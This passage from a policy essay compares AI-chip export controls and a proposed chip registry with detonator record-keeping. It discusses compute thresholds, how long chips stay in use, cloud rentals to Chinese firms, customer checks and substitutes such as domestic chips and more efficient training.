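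Counting chips would become less useful as chips got faster. The November rule instead uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Its threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. The January rule on sales to China covers chips scoring up to 21,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. About 570 chips just under that limit would reach the November threshold. A registry could use the same measure for losses, with a rack as a simple minimum.

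### A record that stays open for years

A quarry can close its record of a detonator once the blaster has fired it, often within weeks of delivery. A chip may stay in use for years, and its first owner may give it up long before it stops working.

Evidence on how long chips last is limited. In the group Avellar and Grunewald described, faults forced data centres to replace about 0.45% of chips a year. At that rate, about 98 of every 100 chips would still be working after five years, although faults may become more common as chips age.

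Companies often want newer chips well before then. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that American data centres were already decommissioning H200s, which Nvidia had started shipping in 2024. At the time, Chinese companies were seeking permission to buy H200s. A chip that is no longer worth its electricity to an American cloud company can still be valuable to someone who cannot buy a better one. The Janford smuggling case involved an even older chip, the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

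Little public data exists on the lawful second-hand trade, but black-market prices show why it needs watching. Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300s had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026. Computer equipment normally loses value with age, but if tighter controls push up the price of restricted chips, owners who previously had no reason to sell illegally may gain one.

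The law can also change while a chip is in use. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance that let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they had already installed. In November, it told some of the same kinds of operators that they would need a licence to continue serving Chinese customers. Few detonators stored in a magazine in May would still have been there in November.

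A registry would therefore need regular checks of its entries as well as a report at each sale. Suppose one entry in ten became wrong each year because an owner moved, sold or scrapped chips without reporting it. After five years, 59% of the original entries would still be right. A yearly stock count like the one ATF requires would catch many of these errors before they built up.

The registry would not have to track every chip forever. It would be better to stop tracking a model when the government no longer restricts its export than when it makes up only a small share of world capacity. If that capacity keeps doubling every seven months, all the chips in use today will make up less than 3% of it in three years, but a buyer cut off from new chips will still want them.

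### Renting a chip without moving it

Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia. The registry lists the right owner, an inspector counts the right number, and every chip replies promptly to a server in Singapore. None of these checks would reveal who is using the chips. A detonator log has no similar gap, because a detonator can only set off an explosion where it is.

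This arrangement is common. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays press reports that Megaspeed and a Malaysian cloud company, Aolani, have provided AI computing to Alibaba and ByteDance. According to Gear Live, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a more serious allegation in July, that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers it reached through Thailand. That allegation has not been tested in court.

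For years, American export law did not treat this kind of rental as an export. The Bureau said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent one lawfully.

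The November 2026 rule narrows that gap by requiring a licence for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's threshold also applies to the total across data centres networked to work as one. A provider could not avoid the requirement by giving a customer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Thailand and linking the two sites. But if the customer rented them from two unrelated providers, each provider might be below the threshold.

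Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. If that figure is right, the rule is already having an effect, although some of the business may only be waiting for licences.

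#### What a cloud provider has to check

An explosives dealer verifies a quarry's permit and asks what the explosives are for. A cloud provider has to ask similar questions and also find out who owns the customer. If a new company in Singapore wanted to rent 2,000 chips, the provider would identify its directors, trace its shareholders to any parent company, and find out where that parent is based. It would also check the names against American lists of banned buyers and ask whether the customer planned to resell the computing power.

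The licences for selling H200s to China go further by requiring the exporter to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

An explosives dealer cannot take back a detonator after learning that the buyer lied, but Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already measure customers' use for billing and can cut off access immediately. A false name is therefore less damaging if the provider keeps checking, because it might notice that a supposed architecture firm was using 2,000 chips day and night.

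Closer monitoring burdens honest customers. To catch someone who splits a large job among many accounts, a provider may need to compare payment details and usage patterns across all its customers. Tang and Tran warn that this would affect researchers and start-ups far more than foreign governments.

The November rule may also require providers to learn what customers are running. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. If ByteDance rents 5,000 chips, whether the provider needs a licence could depend on whether ByteDance uses them to recommend videos or to train a new model. The provider could take ByteDance's word, but that would be a weak check because ByteDance would have a strong reason to say it was recommending videos.

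Downing reports that Nvidia has a simpler policy, which requires its overseas cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. This should discourage companies set up mainly to serve China, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on computing power. If the quota applies to capacity, a provider with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, more than 60 times the government's threshold.

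#### Chips inside the United States

The rule concerns exported chips and overseas data centres, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer power over such rentals. The House took up the bill on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) and passed it by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there.

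A milder bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help companies that want to report a suspicious customer but worry about the legal consequences, though it would have little effect on companies that choose not to look for misuse.

If a registry is meant to show who could train the most capable models, it should record large customers as well as owners. Data centres could report any customer that rents more than a set amount of computing power. They should do so when the rental starts, because a customer could finish training and leave long before the next annual report. A training run that takes 29,000 chips 100 days would take 290,000 chips only ten days, if the work divided perfectly.

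### What people use instead

Controls on detonators and chips both lose some value if people can find a substitute. Someone who cannot get commercial explosives may make a weaker or less reliable explosive at home. ATF's figures suggest this is common, since they show far more homemade explosives than blasting products used as main charges. Governments can restrict some ingredients, but many have ordinary uses. The maker also risks an accident or a failed bomb, so controls can save lives even when they don't stop the attempt.

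For AI chips, the main substitutes are Chinese. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could allow sales of up to a million H200-class chips to China. That would be about four times the computing power China could make itself in 2026. China's own output would therefore equal about 250,000 H200s, which have roughly the same peak speed as H100s. Measured by peak speed, smugglers brought in more computing power per year in 2024 and 2025 than Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

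Even so, 250,000 is more than eight times the 29,000 needed for the training run above. Chinese chips may be harder to use together, which would raise the number needed, but probably not enough to prevent such a run. American controls can limit how many large models Chinese companies train and how quickly, but they can no longer prevent all large-scale training in China.

The Chinese government also seems willing to accept fewer chips now so that it can depend less on American ones later. Crawford, citing a House committee, reports that American officials cleared Chinese companies to buy 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD in the six months to May 2026. But according to a Reuters report he quotes, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports. Tang and Tran think stricter conditions on American chips could strengthen this preference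 for Chinese ones. A country that switches to its own chips builds up an industry that makes the next switch easier, unlike a bomber who switches to homemade explosives.

Better training methods are another substitute, because they reduce the number of chips needed for the same result. If the requirement halved every year, the 29,000 chips would fall to about 900 after five years, close to the November rule's threshold. A company can also save computing power through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with an American model. Anyone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to train one.

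This creates a threshold problem that detonators do not have, because T for a detonator is always 1. To track who could train the most capable models, a government can raise its threshold as the largest training runs grow. But to track who could train a model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as methods improve. The list of companies above that falling threshold would get longer every year, until the government could no longer check them properly. A registry could therefore give officials several years' warning about a dangerous ability but could not keep that ability rare forever.

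Critics quoted by Gear Live object that controls on remote access only move the demand for computing power elsewhere, and some of it will move. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may do more of their training at home and run the finished models overseas. Tang and Tran warn that tighter cloud rules could also increase smuggling. But Crawford cites a Reuters report that the new limits could delay some Chinese models and lengthen the time between major releases, which would be unlikely if Chinese companies had an equally good alternative ready.
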